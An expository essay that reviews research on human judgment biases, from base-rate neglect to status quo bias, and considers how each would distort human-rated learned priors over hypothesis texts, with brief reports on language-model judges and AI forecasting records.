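Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, changed the base rate and kept the evidence the same. They told 85 people that psychologists had written descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One description was of Jack, a careful and conservative man of 45 who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

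Going from 30 engineers to 70 should multiply the odds by 5.4, however much a description reveals. The average estimate rose only from 50% to 55%, which multiplies the odds by 1.2. That corresponds to a d of about 0.12, although this figure is rough because it comes from averaging over people and descriptions.

The same people used the base rate correctly when they had no other information. When asked for the chance that a man they knew nothing about was an engineer, they answered 30% in one group and 70% in the other. They also read about Dick, a married man of 30 with high ability who was well liked by his colleagues. This description gave no evidence about whether he was an engineer, yet the median answer for him was 50% in both groups. So a person's d isn't fixed, and even worthless information can lower it.

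Distrusting the information doesn't help much either. In another experiment, 114 psychology graduate students read a sketch of Tom W., an orderly and rather mechanical student, and ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying them. More than 95% ranked computer science above humanities and education, although a separate group estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The sketch was based on projective tests, such as inkblots, and the students thought predictions from such tests would be right only 23% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky told other participants how accurate predictions from similar sketches were. Participants given a lower figure were less confident, but their rankings were no closer to the base rates.

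These were rankings, with no probabilities to calculate. Barnes's pairwise comparisons therefore probably don't prevent base-rate neglect.

### Bags of poker chips

The psychologist Ward Edwards and his colleagues studied conservatism with urns and bags of poker chips. Suppose one bag has 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another has the reverse. An experimenter picks a bag by tossing a coin and draws 12 chips, putting each one back. Eight are red and four are blue. Each red chip beyond the number of blue ones multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the four extra red chips make the mostly red bag about 30 times as likely as the other, a probability of 97%.

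In *Conservatism in human information processing*, Edwards (1968) estimated that people need roughly two to five observations to change their opinion as much as a single observation should change it. That corresponds to a c between 0.2 and 0.5, and an answer between 66% and 84% in the example. In *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, Phillips and Edwards (1966) found that c did not depend on the prior probabilities or on how much data people saw, but conservatism was weaker when each observation was less informative. Edwards concluded that the main cause is probably that people can't combine the evidence from several chips, even though they understand what each chip indicates.

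*The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 2002) offers a later explanation that covers both overconfidence and underconfidence. As Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues (2001) summarise it in *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets*, people attend too much to the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) and too little to its weight (how statistically reliable it is). Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 60% of the time or one that lands heads 40% of the time. Three heads in three tosses and ten heads in seventeen both raise the probability that the coin favours heads to 77%, because only the surplus of three heads over tails matters. But 100% heads looks much more impressive than 59%, so the explanation predicts that people will be too confident after the small sample and not confident enough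 after the large one.

If this is right, c can exceed 1 for a few striking observations and fall well below 1 for a large body of mildly favourable ones. A judge would then overrate a hypothesis with two or three dramatic successes and underrate one with a long record of slightly outperforming its rivals. Griffin and Tversky list physicians, lawyers, engineers and security analysts among the professionals found to be overconfident in studies. Weather forecasters are an exception, since they soon learn whether it rained. People who judge the plausibility of long texts about how the world works would rarely get such quick feedback.

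### A fault of reasoning or of presentation

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that base-rate neglect largely comes from the way experimenters pose their questions. One remedy is to use natural frequencies, which are counts from a single population. For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 residents have a disease, and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 without it, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 people with positive results are ill, or 7.8%. The counts already include the base rate, so nobody has to remember to multiply by it.

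Natural frequencies help, but most people still get the answer wrong. In a paper collected in *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2019), Weber, Binder and Krauss ask why only 24% of people can solve such problems even in this format, and suggest a "frequency phobia". Psychologists also disagree about why the format helps. Some think it helps because it shows how the groups fit inside one another, in which case a good diagram or clearer wording might work as well as counts.

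The other remedy is to make the random sampling real. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) repeated the lawyer-engineer experiment in *Presentation and Content* because they thought people might not see the problem as one about sampling. When participants saw the descriptions being drawn, they neglected the base rate considerably less. This suggests that the original participants could reason about base rates but did not see why a stated proportion was relevant to Jack.

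Whichever side is right, designers of a learned prior can decide how to present prediction questions, and they could require Z to state its rates as counts. Judgments of a theory's prior probability are harder to fix this way, because nobody can watch a theory being drawn at random from a population of theories, and a count such as "3 of 100 theories like this one survived" depends on which theories are considered similar.

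### Leaving the multiplication to a program

In Christiano's scheme, a program combines the prior judgment with the prediction judgments and gives each its full weight. This removes part of the problem, because people's errors in combining them can't distort the result.

Edwards had proposed the same division of labour for military intelligence in the 1960s. In *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966), he tested it with 34 students, who worked through a simulated crisis set in 1975. Each scenario contained 60 reports from radar, satellites and spies, and the students weighed five possible wars against peace. One group judged only how much more likely each report was under each war than under peace, and a computer combined their judgements using Bayes' rule. Another group kept running odds themselves. When the computer's odds for a war reached 99 to 1,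 the second group's had typically reached 4 to 1.

The simulation had no correct answer, so it can't show whether the computer's more extreme conclusions were also more accurate. In a smaller experiment that did have a correct answer, the computer-combined odds were roughly as extreme as they should have been, sometimes a bit more and sometimes less, and far better than the odds people estimated directly. But in an earlier study by another group, which used a very complicated task about predicting bombing targets, the method did slightly worse than unaided judgment.

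Edwards also had 11 of the students repeat the task, and six of them could see the odds that their judgments had produced so far. For those six, evidence moved the odds only about two-thirds as far as it did for the other five, apparently because they adjusted their answers to get the odds they wanted. For the same reason, the people who make prediction judgments in Christiano's scheme should not know how well Z is scoring.

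The experimenters had planned to ask for the probability of each report under each hypothesis, which is much closer to P(y|x,Z). Six of them tried this on 777 reports and found it impossible because irrelevant details dominated the estimates. For example, a report that the cake at a diplomatic reception had candied flowers on it is more probable than a report that it had candied edelweiss, whether or not war is coming. The experimenters therefore asked for ratios of these probabilities, in which such details cancel. Judges would face the same difficulty if y were a paragraph of text instead of a short label. Designers could then ask how much more likely the answer is under Z than under one standard hypothesis, just as the students compared every war with peace.

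Multiplying ratios also assumes that each report adds something new. Edwards deliberately used unrelated reports and thought the advantage might be smaller for a developing story in which later reports partly repeat earlier ones.

### Theories of a kind that rarely succeeds

The division of labour doesn't help if Prior(Z) already contains the error. The program starts from Prior(Z), but a person has to read Z to arrive at it. That reader ought to weigh how convincing the text is against how often theories of that kind turn out to be true. The text corresponds to the description of Jack, and the theories' success rate corresponds to the number of engineers in the sample.

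For example, suppose that one in a hundred new theories about diet holds up, and that true ones describe a plausible biological mechanism twice as often as false ones. A new theory that describes such a mechanism should have a probability of 2.0%. A reader with a d of 0.5 would give it 17%, which overrates it by 2.1 nats. If the data favour a more ordinary rival by 0.05 nats per question, it would take about 43 questions to offset that error. The same reader would not make this mistake about a type of theory that holds up half the time, because its log prior odds are zero.

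This error favours theories of a kind that rarely succeeds, and a search would make it worse because it can generate any number of them. Each would have a good mechanism and a convincing description, and all of them would be rated too highly.

People used base rates properly when they had no description, so designers could ask for the success rate of such theories before anyone reads Z and have the program combine it with a judgment of the text. Someone would still have to decide which theories to count as similar. A claim that sugar causes a certain cancer could count as a theory about diet, a theory about cancer, or a theory supported by one large trial, and these groups may have very different success rates.

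### Base rates stated inside the hypothesis

People may also neglect the base rates that Z itself contains. The following example is a calculation that no experiment has tested. Suppose Z accurately describes the disease and the test, including the 1% base rate, and the data consist of residents who tested positive. Readers of Z should give each resident a 7.8% chance of having the disease, but readers with a c of 1 and a d of 0.5 will say 46%. This lowers the accurate Z's log-likelihood by an average of 0.35 nats per resident, or 349 nats over a thousand residents, because errors in prediction judgments recur with every data point.

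Suppose another version of Z claims that only 1 resident in 9,800 has the disease. Readers who give the base rate half its proper weight in effect take the square root of its odds. Here that gives the true odds, so they will arrive at exactly 7.8%, and the false version fits the data perfectly. Even if judges find its base rate a million times less plausible than the true one, its score drops by only 13.8 nats, and the search will still rank it far above the true version.

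The exaggeration offsets the readers' error only as long as they keep making it:

| Question and readers | Correct answer | Answer using the accurate Z | Answer using the exaggerated Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test, readers with d = 0.5 | 7.8% | 46% | 7.8% |
| No test result, so readers use the base rate alone | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Positive test, readers who apply Bayes' rule correctly | 7.8% | 7.8% | 0.09% |

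If the new questions ask how many beds the town's hospital will need, planners who use the exaggerated Z will expect a hundredth of the true number of patients. The last row is perhaps more worrying. Giving people better tools after the search has finished would make their answers worse, so a remedy for base-rate neglect has to be in place while the search is running.

Conservatism adds another way to fail, because the best-fitting false base rate then depends on how informative the test is. For readers with both exponents at 0.5, that rate is about 1 in 1,200 with the old test. If the hospital then buys a better test, with a likelihood ratio of 100, a resident who tests positive has a 50% chance of having the disease, but readers of the exaggerated Z will say 23%.

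Z could instead accurately state that 7.8% of residents who test positive have the disease, and readers would only have to look it up. This version fits as well as the exaggerated one and deserves a much higher prior, so the search should select it if it finds it. But with ten yes-or-no symptoms instead of one test, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and Z can't list an answer for every combination in a realistic problem.

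Designers could also check the rates stated in Z against ordinary statistics, where these exist, or add questions about untested residents to the data. Each added question would lower the exaggerated Z's score by only 0.036 nats on average, so it would take about 9,700 of them to cancel that Z's advantage on a thousand positive tests.

### Base rates in language models

Recent tests of language models are less informative about base rates than their labels suggest. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) tested GPT-4o (2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) on a problem that 294 people had answered in an earlier experiment. A man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model estimates the chance that the man is the doctor, is told that one of the two recently performed surgery, and estimates the chance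 again. It also estimates what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. The researchers then applied Bayes' rule to the model's figures and compared the result with its second estimate.

Both models came close to the correct answer, as people had. But in at least 99% of trials they gave 0% as the share of nurses who perform surgery. With that figure, whoever performed surgery must be the doctor, whatever the base rate. Claude put the chance that the surgeon was the doctor at 100% in all 210 sessions when it gave the percentages for surgery first, but its median answer was 95% when it gave them last. In that order, it had not fully used the percentages it was about to give.

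Vitali and Banaji also asked the models about a person who had given the same kind of answer, judging a surgeon more likely to be a man. The models rated this person as less competent and less moral, and did so more strongly than people had in the earlier experiment. Human judges might react the same way to a hypothesis that states an accurate base rate about a social group, and so give it too low a prior even if they use that base rate in their own predictions.

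Other tests are hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues pooled their base-rate questions with questions on three other biases. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) has an item labelled "base rate neglect" that is actually the Linda question about conjunctions.

The lawyer-engineer design would be a better test. Designers could give a learned prior the same description of a theory twice, once saying that 30% of such theories succeed and once saying 70%, and check whether the odds it gives for success change by a factor of 5.4.

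## The preference for coherent stories and simple explanations

The description of Jack outweighed the base rate because it was convincing. Z would be several pages long, and a search could adjust almost everything that makes prose convincing. Readers tend to find an account more believable when its parts support one another, it names few causes, it is easy to read, or they have heard its claims before. These preferences are common, and a person can have all of them and still give coherent probabilities.

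The four properties often occur together, but they are distinct. Suppose a bus is always late. "The depot moved across town, so the drivers start in the worst of the traffic and never catch up" is a story whose parts support one another. "The engine is old and the driver is new" is just as easy to read but names two unrelated causes, while "the engine is old" names only one. Any of these could be familiar to a passenger who has heard it repeatedly from a neighbour. Psychologists call a story coherent when its parts support one another, but "story coherence" is a clearer name because "coherent" has a different meaning when applied to probabilities.

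### Evidence in story order

Jurors hear evidence out of order, from witnesses who each know only part of it. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, argue that jurors build a story of what happened, with motives and causes, and then choose the verdict that fits it best. In an earlier experiment, mock jurors tended to "recognise" sentences that fitted the story behind their verdict, even when the evidence had not included them. But the jurors might have reached the verdict first and then made up the story to justify it.

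Pennington and Hastie tested whether stories affect verdicts by playing 130 students a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with 50 statements for the prosecution and 50 for the defence. Each side's statements came either in the order the events happened (story order) or in the order witnesses gave them at the trial. The table shows the share of students who chose a guilty verdict.

| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
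|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

All four groups heard the same statements, so the order alone moved the conviction rate from 31% to 78%, a difference of 2.1 nats in log-odds. If designers scored hypotheses by the log-odds of judges' votes, a hypothesis might gain about this much over a rival from the order of its sentences. When both sides' statements were in the same order, the conviction rates were similar, at 59% and 63%, so designers could probably remove much of the effect by putting every candidate into the same format before judges see it.

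*The O.J. Simpson Stories* (Hastie and Pennington, 1996) says that for jurors to accept a story, it has to account for the evidence and be consistent, plausible and complete. Jurors are also more confident in a story that has no good rival. Consistency and plausibility belong in a prior judgment, but accounting for the evidence doesn't, because the sum over the data already measures that. Completeness is more of a problem, because a story seems incomplete if it leaves out a motive or attributes something to coincidence, and a writer can fix this by adding a claim that fills the gap. The extra claim makes the story seem more complete but, by the conjunction rule, can't make it more probable.

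Readers also fill in gaps themselves, which could distort the prediction judgments. People who answer questions using Z are supposed to rely on the claims in Z. If they also rely on connections they added, as the mock jurors seem to have done, their predictions depend partly on claims whose plausibility nobody has judged.

A good story can distract people from the quality of its sources. According to Hastie and Pennington in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, jurors give too little weight to the credibility of sources and the strength of each step of the inference. A theory of diet based on one small survey might therefore seem as good as one based on several large trials, if their stories are equally good.

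Most of this research is about criminal trials, in which people act on motives, so a text about monetary policy may not affect readers in the same way. *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments* (Hastie, 1999) extends the theory to lawsuits against companies. It also reports an unpublished experiment in which 75% of mock jurors convicted when the opening statement introduced the prosecution's story, compared with 40% when it introduced the defence's. A short summary at the start of Z might have a similar effect.

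### Few causes and few unchecked predictions

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) measured how much people favour explanations with fewer causes. She asked 144 students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. One disease caused both symptoms, and two others caused one each. The students read how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease, then chose the explanation they found most satisfying.

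In one version, 50 aliens have the single disease, 268 have one of the other two diseases, and 280 have the other. If those two are independent, about 100 aliens have both, so the pair is twice as probable as the single disease. Yet 67% of students chose the single disease, so a majority vote would have picked the less probable explanation. Even when the pair was ten times as probable, more than a third chose the single disease.

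The students responded to the numbers about as strongly as they should have, but they chose as if the single disease were about four times as probable, relative to the pair, as the numbers implied (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6). On a log scale, this is a bias of about 1.4 nats toward the simpler explanation. Most of the students knew how to calculate the probability of having both diseases, since 69% solved a separate problem that required it.

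Stating that probability outright made people much less likely to choose the single disease. In a version where the pair was one and a half times as probable, 61% chose the single disease. When Lombrozo told another group that about 73 aliens had both diseases, only 17% did. When people were asked for the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one, 46% chose the single disease, which was not reliably different from 61%. People therefore seem to use simplicity as a substitute for a probability they don't have or haven't worked out, and judges of a long Z would nearly always be in that position.

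Choosing the simple explanation can also affect how people remember the evidence. In another experiment, students saw the aliens on a series of screens and later estimated how common each disease was. In the version where the pair of diseases was twice as probable as the single disease, students who had chosen the single disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average, while those who had chosen the pair estimated the single disease's frequency at 8%. The correct figure was about 7%.

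The preference for simple explanations depends on how the causes are arranged. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports that, among 544 adults, the preference was strongest when the causes explained two independent effects, modest when two causes jointly produced one effect, and reversed in a third arrangement. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, suggest that people treat simplicity as a sign that an explanation is probable before seeing the data, and complexity as a sign that it will fit the data. In Christiano's scheme, a judge who raises Prior(Z) because a complicated text looks able to explain a lot would count its fit twice.

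A search might also make an explanation look simpler by adding to it. Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, found that people judge simplicity by the number of causes an explanation leaves unexplained. An alien with two unrelated diseases has two unexplained causes. If the text adds that the alien caught both because of a weak immune system, only the weak immune system is left unexplained. The explanation then seems simpler, but by the conjunction rule, the addition can't have made it more probable.

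People also dislike explanations that predict something nobody has checked. The psychologists Sangeet Khemlani, Abigail Sussman and Daniel Oppenheimer reported this in 2011 and called it latent scope bias. Suppose two diseases are equally common. One always causes a rash, and the other always causes a rash and a low blood count. If a patient has a rash and nobody has tested their blood, the two diseases are still equally probable, but people tend to favour the one that causes only a rash. Other psychologists have suggested that people guess the missing test result, reasoning as if this patient's blood count were normal because most people's are.

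Latent scope bias could be especially harmful to a learned prior. Z is useful because it has implications for the new questions, but nobody has the answers to those questions, so a reader would see the implications as unchecked predictions. A text that makes extra claims should get a lower prior, but the bias appears even when the two explanations are equally probable. It would push the search towards texts that fit the old data and imply little about anything else.

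### Reading ease and repetition

In psychology, a statement's fluency is how easily people take it in. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were either easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict and the easy-to-read ones true more often, although the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true.

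The usual explanation is that people notice that a statement feels easy to process but not why. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out that a valid argument is also easier to follow than a muddled one, so ease is sometimes a sign that an argument is valid. Designers can standardise colour and typeface without losing useful information, but sentence structure and vocabulary are harder to standardise because clear wording may reflect clear thinking.

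Repetition has a similar effect. In a typical experiment on the illusory truth effect, people read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, then rate the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. They rate the repeated statements as somewhat truer. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Studies with weak or negative results appeared to be missing from the literature. After correction for this, the average effect was 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If ratings are roughly normally distributed, a repeated statement would get a higher rating than a comparable new one about 60% of the time.

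*The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) gives further reason to think that the illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes statements seem truer, is real. It is a registered report, so the researchers committed to their methods before collecting data. The 567 people in the analysis gave repeated statements an average truth rating of 4.52, compared with 4.14 for new ones. The effect appeared at every delay tested, up to a month. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) repeated statements up to 27 times and found that belief kept rising.

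A search could unintentionally repeat claims to judges. Successive candidates will often be slight revisions of one another, so a judge who rates twenty drafts may read most of the claims twenty times. A claim that enters the text early then becomes more believable merely because the search has kept it. Fresh judges would prevent this. The effect may also be weaker here than in most experiments, since Ye and colleagues conclude that assessing truth at the first exposure may reduce it, and judging plausibility is close to assessing truth. Relevant knowledge and rewards for accuracy do not eliminate the effect.

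Z can also repeat a claim. As with Irving's paraphrases about huskies, the repetition hardly changes the probability of Z as a whole. If it makes readers more confident, the search gets a higher rating with almost no trade-off.

### Whether mutual support is a sign of truth

Philosophers have asked whether people are right to believe a set of claims more when the claims support one another. In 1946, C. I. Lewis argued that witnesses who are individually unreliable can be convincing together if they independently tell the same story.

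For example, suppose one of 100 residents has broken a window. Each witness names the culprit half the time and otherwise names one of the other 99 at random. If one witness names a resident, the chance that this resident did it is 50%. If a second witness independently names the same resident, the chance rises to 99%, because two witnesses would rarely pick the same wrong person by accident. If the second witness is only repeating what the first one said, the chance stays at 50%.

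The claims in Z are more like the copied testimony, since they all come from one search that may have kept them because they fit together. Z's agreement with facts that different people established separately is better evidence, and is part of what Hastie and Pennington mean by plausibility. A reader who finds Z convincing may not know which kind of agreement convinced them.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) and Erik Olsson (2005) proved that no measure of how well claims fit together can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets is more likely to be true. This is so even if the sources are independent and equally reliable and the two sets start out equally probable.

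In a small example of the problem, two towns, Ashby and Barton, each have ten equally likely suspects. Each town has three independent witnesses. One reports that the culprit is tall, another that the culprit has red hair, and the third that the culprit walks with a limp. Exactly one suspect in each town has all three features. In Ashby, each of the other nine has one of them. In Barton, one other suspect has two, and the remaining eight have none. The features are more coherent in Barton, where half of the suspects with any of them have all three, compared with one in ten in Ashby.

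| How many times likelier a report is if true than if false | Chance all three reports are true, Ashby | Chance all three reports are true, Barton |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 40% |
| 8 | 88% | 88% |
| 20 | 98% | 95% |

The more coherent reports are more likely to be true when the witnesses are weak, but less likely when the witnesses are strong. Strong witnesses almost rule out a suspect who has only one of the features, but they leave some doubt about the suspect in Barton who has two. Coherence alone is therefore not enough to decide which town's reports to trust more. It could still be a useful rule of thumb, since the proofs show only that more coherent reports aren't guaranteed to be more likely true.

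Mutual support between claims can legitimately raise a text's prior. Suppose two claims are each 50% likely. If they are unrelated, the chance that both are true is 25%. If the truth of one makes the other 90% likely, the chance is 45%, a gain of 0.6 nats in log probability. A text whose claims support each other therefore deserves a smaller penalty for its length than a list of unrelated claims. But judges reward coherence too much if they rate the text as more plausible than its least likely claim.

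### Why a simplicity preference is worth keeping

Removing the preference for simple explanations altogether would defeat part of the purpose of using human judgment, because Barnes wanted the learned prior partly to capture scientists' preference for simple theories. Complicated theories can fit accidents in the data, as Lombrozo notes, and then predict new cases badly, like the guidebook with a special rule for every odd photograph. If the search returns a single Z, the prior has to supply the whole penalty for complexity.

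Lombrozo's planet example shows how large that penalty can be. If each disease affects 50 of the 750 aliens, the single disease is 15 times as probable as the pair, so a lead of 2.7 nats for the simpler explanation is justified. Lombrozo measured a lead 1.4 nats larger than the frequencies justified. In this case, a designer who removed the whole preference would replace a 1.4-nat error with a 2.7-nat error.

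*Simplicity and Probability in Human Judgment* (Brooke-Wilson, Rosenfeld and colleagues) describes both the mechanism and the justification of the preference as contested. Coherence checks can't show how much of the preference is justified, just as they couldn't show whether the bus newcomer's 0.8 and 0.2 were justified.

Designers would need a record of how often simpler explanations proved right. They could collect past pairs of explanations that fitted the evidence of their day equally well but differed in the number of causes, and have judges who don't know the outcomes rate them. Suppose the simpler explanation proved right in 70% of the pairs, but judges gave it an average probability of 90%. In log-odds, the useful part of the preference would be about 0.85 nats and the excess about 1.35. Designers would have to write up the pairs from sources of the time, because later accounts tend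 to make the winning theory look simpler than it did then. A result from medicine also might not hold for economics, where outcomes often have many causes.

Designers can test for biases from order, wording and repetition without knowing which hypotheses are true. They can show the same claims in two orders, or in two paraphrases, and treat any difference in the average rating as an error. They have to be careful with connecting words, though. "The depot moved, so the bus is late" makes a causal claim that "the depot moved, and the bus is late" does not, so the two versions should get different ratings.

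### Raters who favour typical text

People who rate the output of language models seem to have similar preferences. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the tendency to prefer familiar, predictable text "typicality bias". They model a rater's score as

score = true quality + α × log-likelihood + noise,

where the log-likelihood measures how predictable the text is to a language model that has been through pretraining only. If α is above zero, raters prefer the more predictable of two equally good texts.

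Zhang and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more predictable answer tended to get a higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using one pretrained model to measure predictability, and at 0.65 using another.

This is only indirect evidence about plausibility judgments, since the raters were judging helpfulness, and a predictable answer may really be more helpful because it is clearer. Still, the result suggests that people prefer a conventional text to an unusual one even when both are equally accurate.

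Training a model to score well with such raters makes the bias stronger. In Zhang and colleagues' derivation, the trained model raises the original probability of each text to the power 1 + α/β, where β is the strength of a penalty for departing from the original model. If this power is 2, a text that was three times as probable as an equally good alternative becomes nine times as probable. A perfect model of the raters' preferences would not help, because the preferences contain the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that collecting more preference data doesn't remove it either. The paper also finds that training a model to imitate example texts does not always narrow its output, and can bring the variety closer to that of the examples. For a learned prior, this suggests that imitating the judges may do less damage than then searching for whatever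 the imitation rates highest.

Typicality bias would also undermine Christiano's aim of replacing the network's tendencies with human ones. If judges give higher ratings to texts that are more predictable to a language model, their ratings will reintroduce some of the network's tendencies. Human ratings of long texts may then depend on phrasing, as the language model's probabilities did in Ellis's work.

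Using language models as judges probably wouldn't avoid the problem. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that such judges prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. The paper itself finds that training after pretraining makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes which text it prefers as a judge. Redoing that later training may therefore do little to correct the preference.

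Designers could estimate α for their own judges and subtract the typicality term from each rating. But *Is the Judge Its Twin?* notes that text sampled to be improbable is often defective, so some of the preference for predictable text is justified. Subtracting the whole term could make the search favour garbled hypotheses.

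## Status quo bias and the pull of existing beliefs

Judges who prefer familiar wording may also favor the status quo. "Status quo bias" can mean preferring to leave things as they are, judging something good because it exists, or expecting little to change. Only the last is a judgment of probability, but the other two can affect such judgments.

### Preferring and approving of what exists

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave 486 students a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one problem, the student inherits a large sum and chooses among four investments. When the inheritance came as cash, 32% chose municipal bonds. That share was 47% when much of the money was already in municipal bonds, and 21% when much of it was in one of the other three investments, even though switching cost almost nothing. Across all the problems, Samuelson and Zeckhauser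 estimated that if two options would otherwise be equally popular, making one the status quo raises its share to 59%. *Revisiting status quo bias* reports a preregistered replication with two samples of just over 300 Americans, which found the effect in three of four problems.

59% is a lead of 0.36 nats in log-odds. A hypothesis might gain about this much in Barnes's pairwise comparisons if judges knew it was the search's current favourite. Designers can withhold that information. They should also randomise the order of the options, since Samuelson and Zeckhauser always listed the status quo first, which may explain part of their effect.

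Another problem asked students to divide scarce water between a town and its farmers. The students gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet if the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 if the commissioner had given it 300,000. A judge deciding whether Z's estimate of a quantity is reasonable might likewise stay too close to the current value, although that value can also be evidence of what works.

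The psychologists Scott Eidelman and Christian Crandall studied the tendency to approve of whatever exists, which they called existence bias. In one experiment, people rated acupuncture more favourably the older they believed it to be. A practice's age could be weak evidence that it works, but people also gave higher ratings to art and food they thought had been around longer.

People who approve of something because it is long established could also judge a hypothesis less probable when it implies that the thing is useless or harmful. For example, someone who thinks well of acupuncture because it is old may find it implausible that a sham treatment relieves pain equally well. The experiments measured approval, so it is unclear how strong the effect on probability judgments would be.

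### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. The psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard demonstrated it in 1983 with arguments such as this one: no addictive things are inexpensive, and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, which would also hold if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes. The researchers told participants to assume the premises and accept only what followed from them. The table shows how often participants accepted the conclusion, over three experiments.

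| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

On average, people accepted valid arguments 32 percentage points more often than invalid ones, and arguments with believable conclusions 47 points more often than those with unbelievable ones. Dube, Rotello and Heit argued in 2010 that a believable conclusion makes people more willing to accept an argument without making them worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. If they are right, designers could estimate this shift in willingness on arguments of known validity and subtract it.

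A prior judgment is supposed to draw on existing beliefs, so belief bias is mainly a problem for the prediction judgment. As a rough illustration, suppose Z implies a set of correct answers, and readers give a probability of 0.89 to those they already find believable but 0.56 to the rest. Z then scores 0.46 nats lower on each surprising answer than on each believable one. The search could recover this loss by adding sentences that state the surprising answers outright, so Z might fill up with special cases, as in the husky guidebook.

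People who use the winning Z on new questions would also be least willing to follow it where it conflicts with what they already thought, which is where they could learn something from it.

### When little changes

Expecting little change is often accurate. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, including experts on particular risks and superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that always predicts no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

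In green technology, the forecasters expected too much change. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

People can also have good reasons to expect slow change. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster expects driverless cars to take over almost completely eventually, but to provide less than 7% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, because companies must expand city by city and deal with new regulations each time. A learned prior that didn't favor slow change at all would lose this kind of knowledge.

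### Exponential growth

Expecting little change leads to large errors when a quantity grows exponentially. In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five years, and asked them to predict its value five years later. The index grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year, so the answer is about 22,000. They reported that in tasks like this it was not unusual for two-thirds of people to give less than a tenth of the correct figure. Neither instructions about exponential growth nor everyday experience of growing quantities improved the answers.

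If Z includes a growth rate, designers could have a program do the extrapolation. That would remove the arithmetic error, but someone would still have to judge how long the growth will last.

### The record of AI forecasts

The 2022 tournament also recorded probabilities for AI milestones. The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to what had happened by mid-2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
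|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. But the four surprises are much weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because they all stem from the same general advance in language models.

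More recent results in mathematics support the same conclusion. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. In *Wave 2* (2025), the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of these problems. The median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

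The first solution, to a problem about the Navier-Stokes equations for the motion of fluids, took about a year. *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (Chivers, 2026) reported it on 8 September 2026. A formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed on 20 November. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls its announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance", though the institute has not yet evaluated either proof for a prize.

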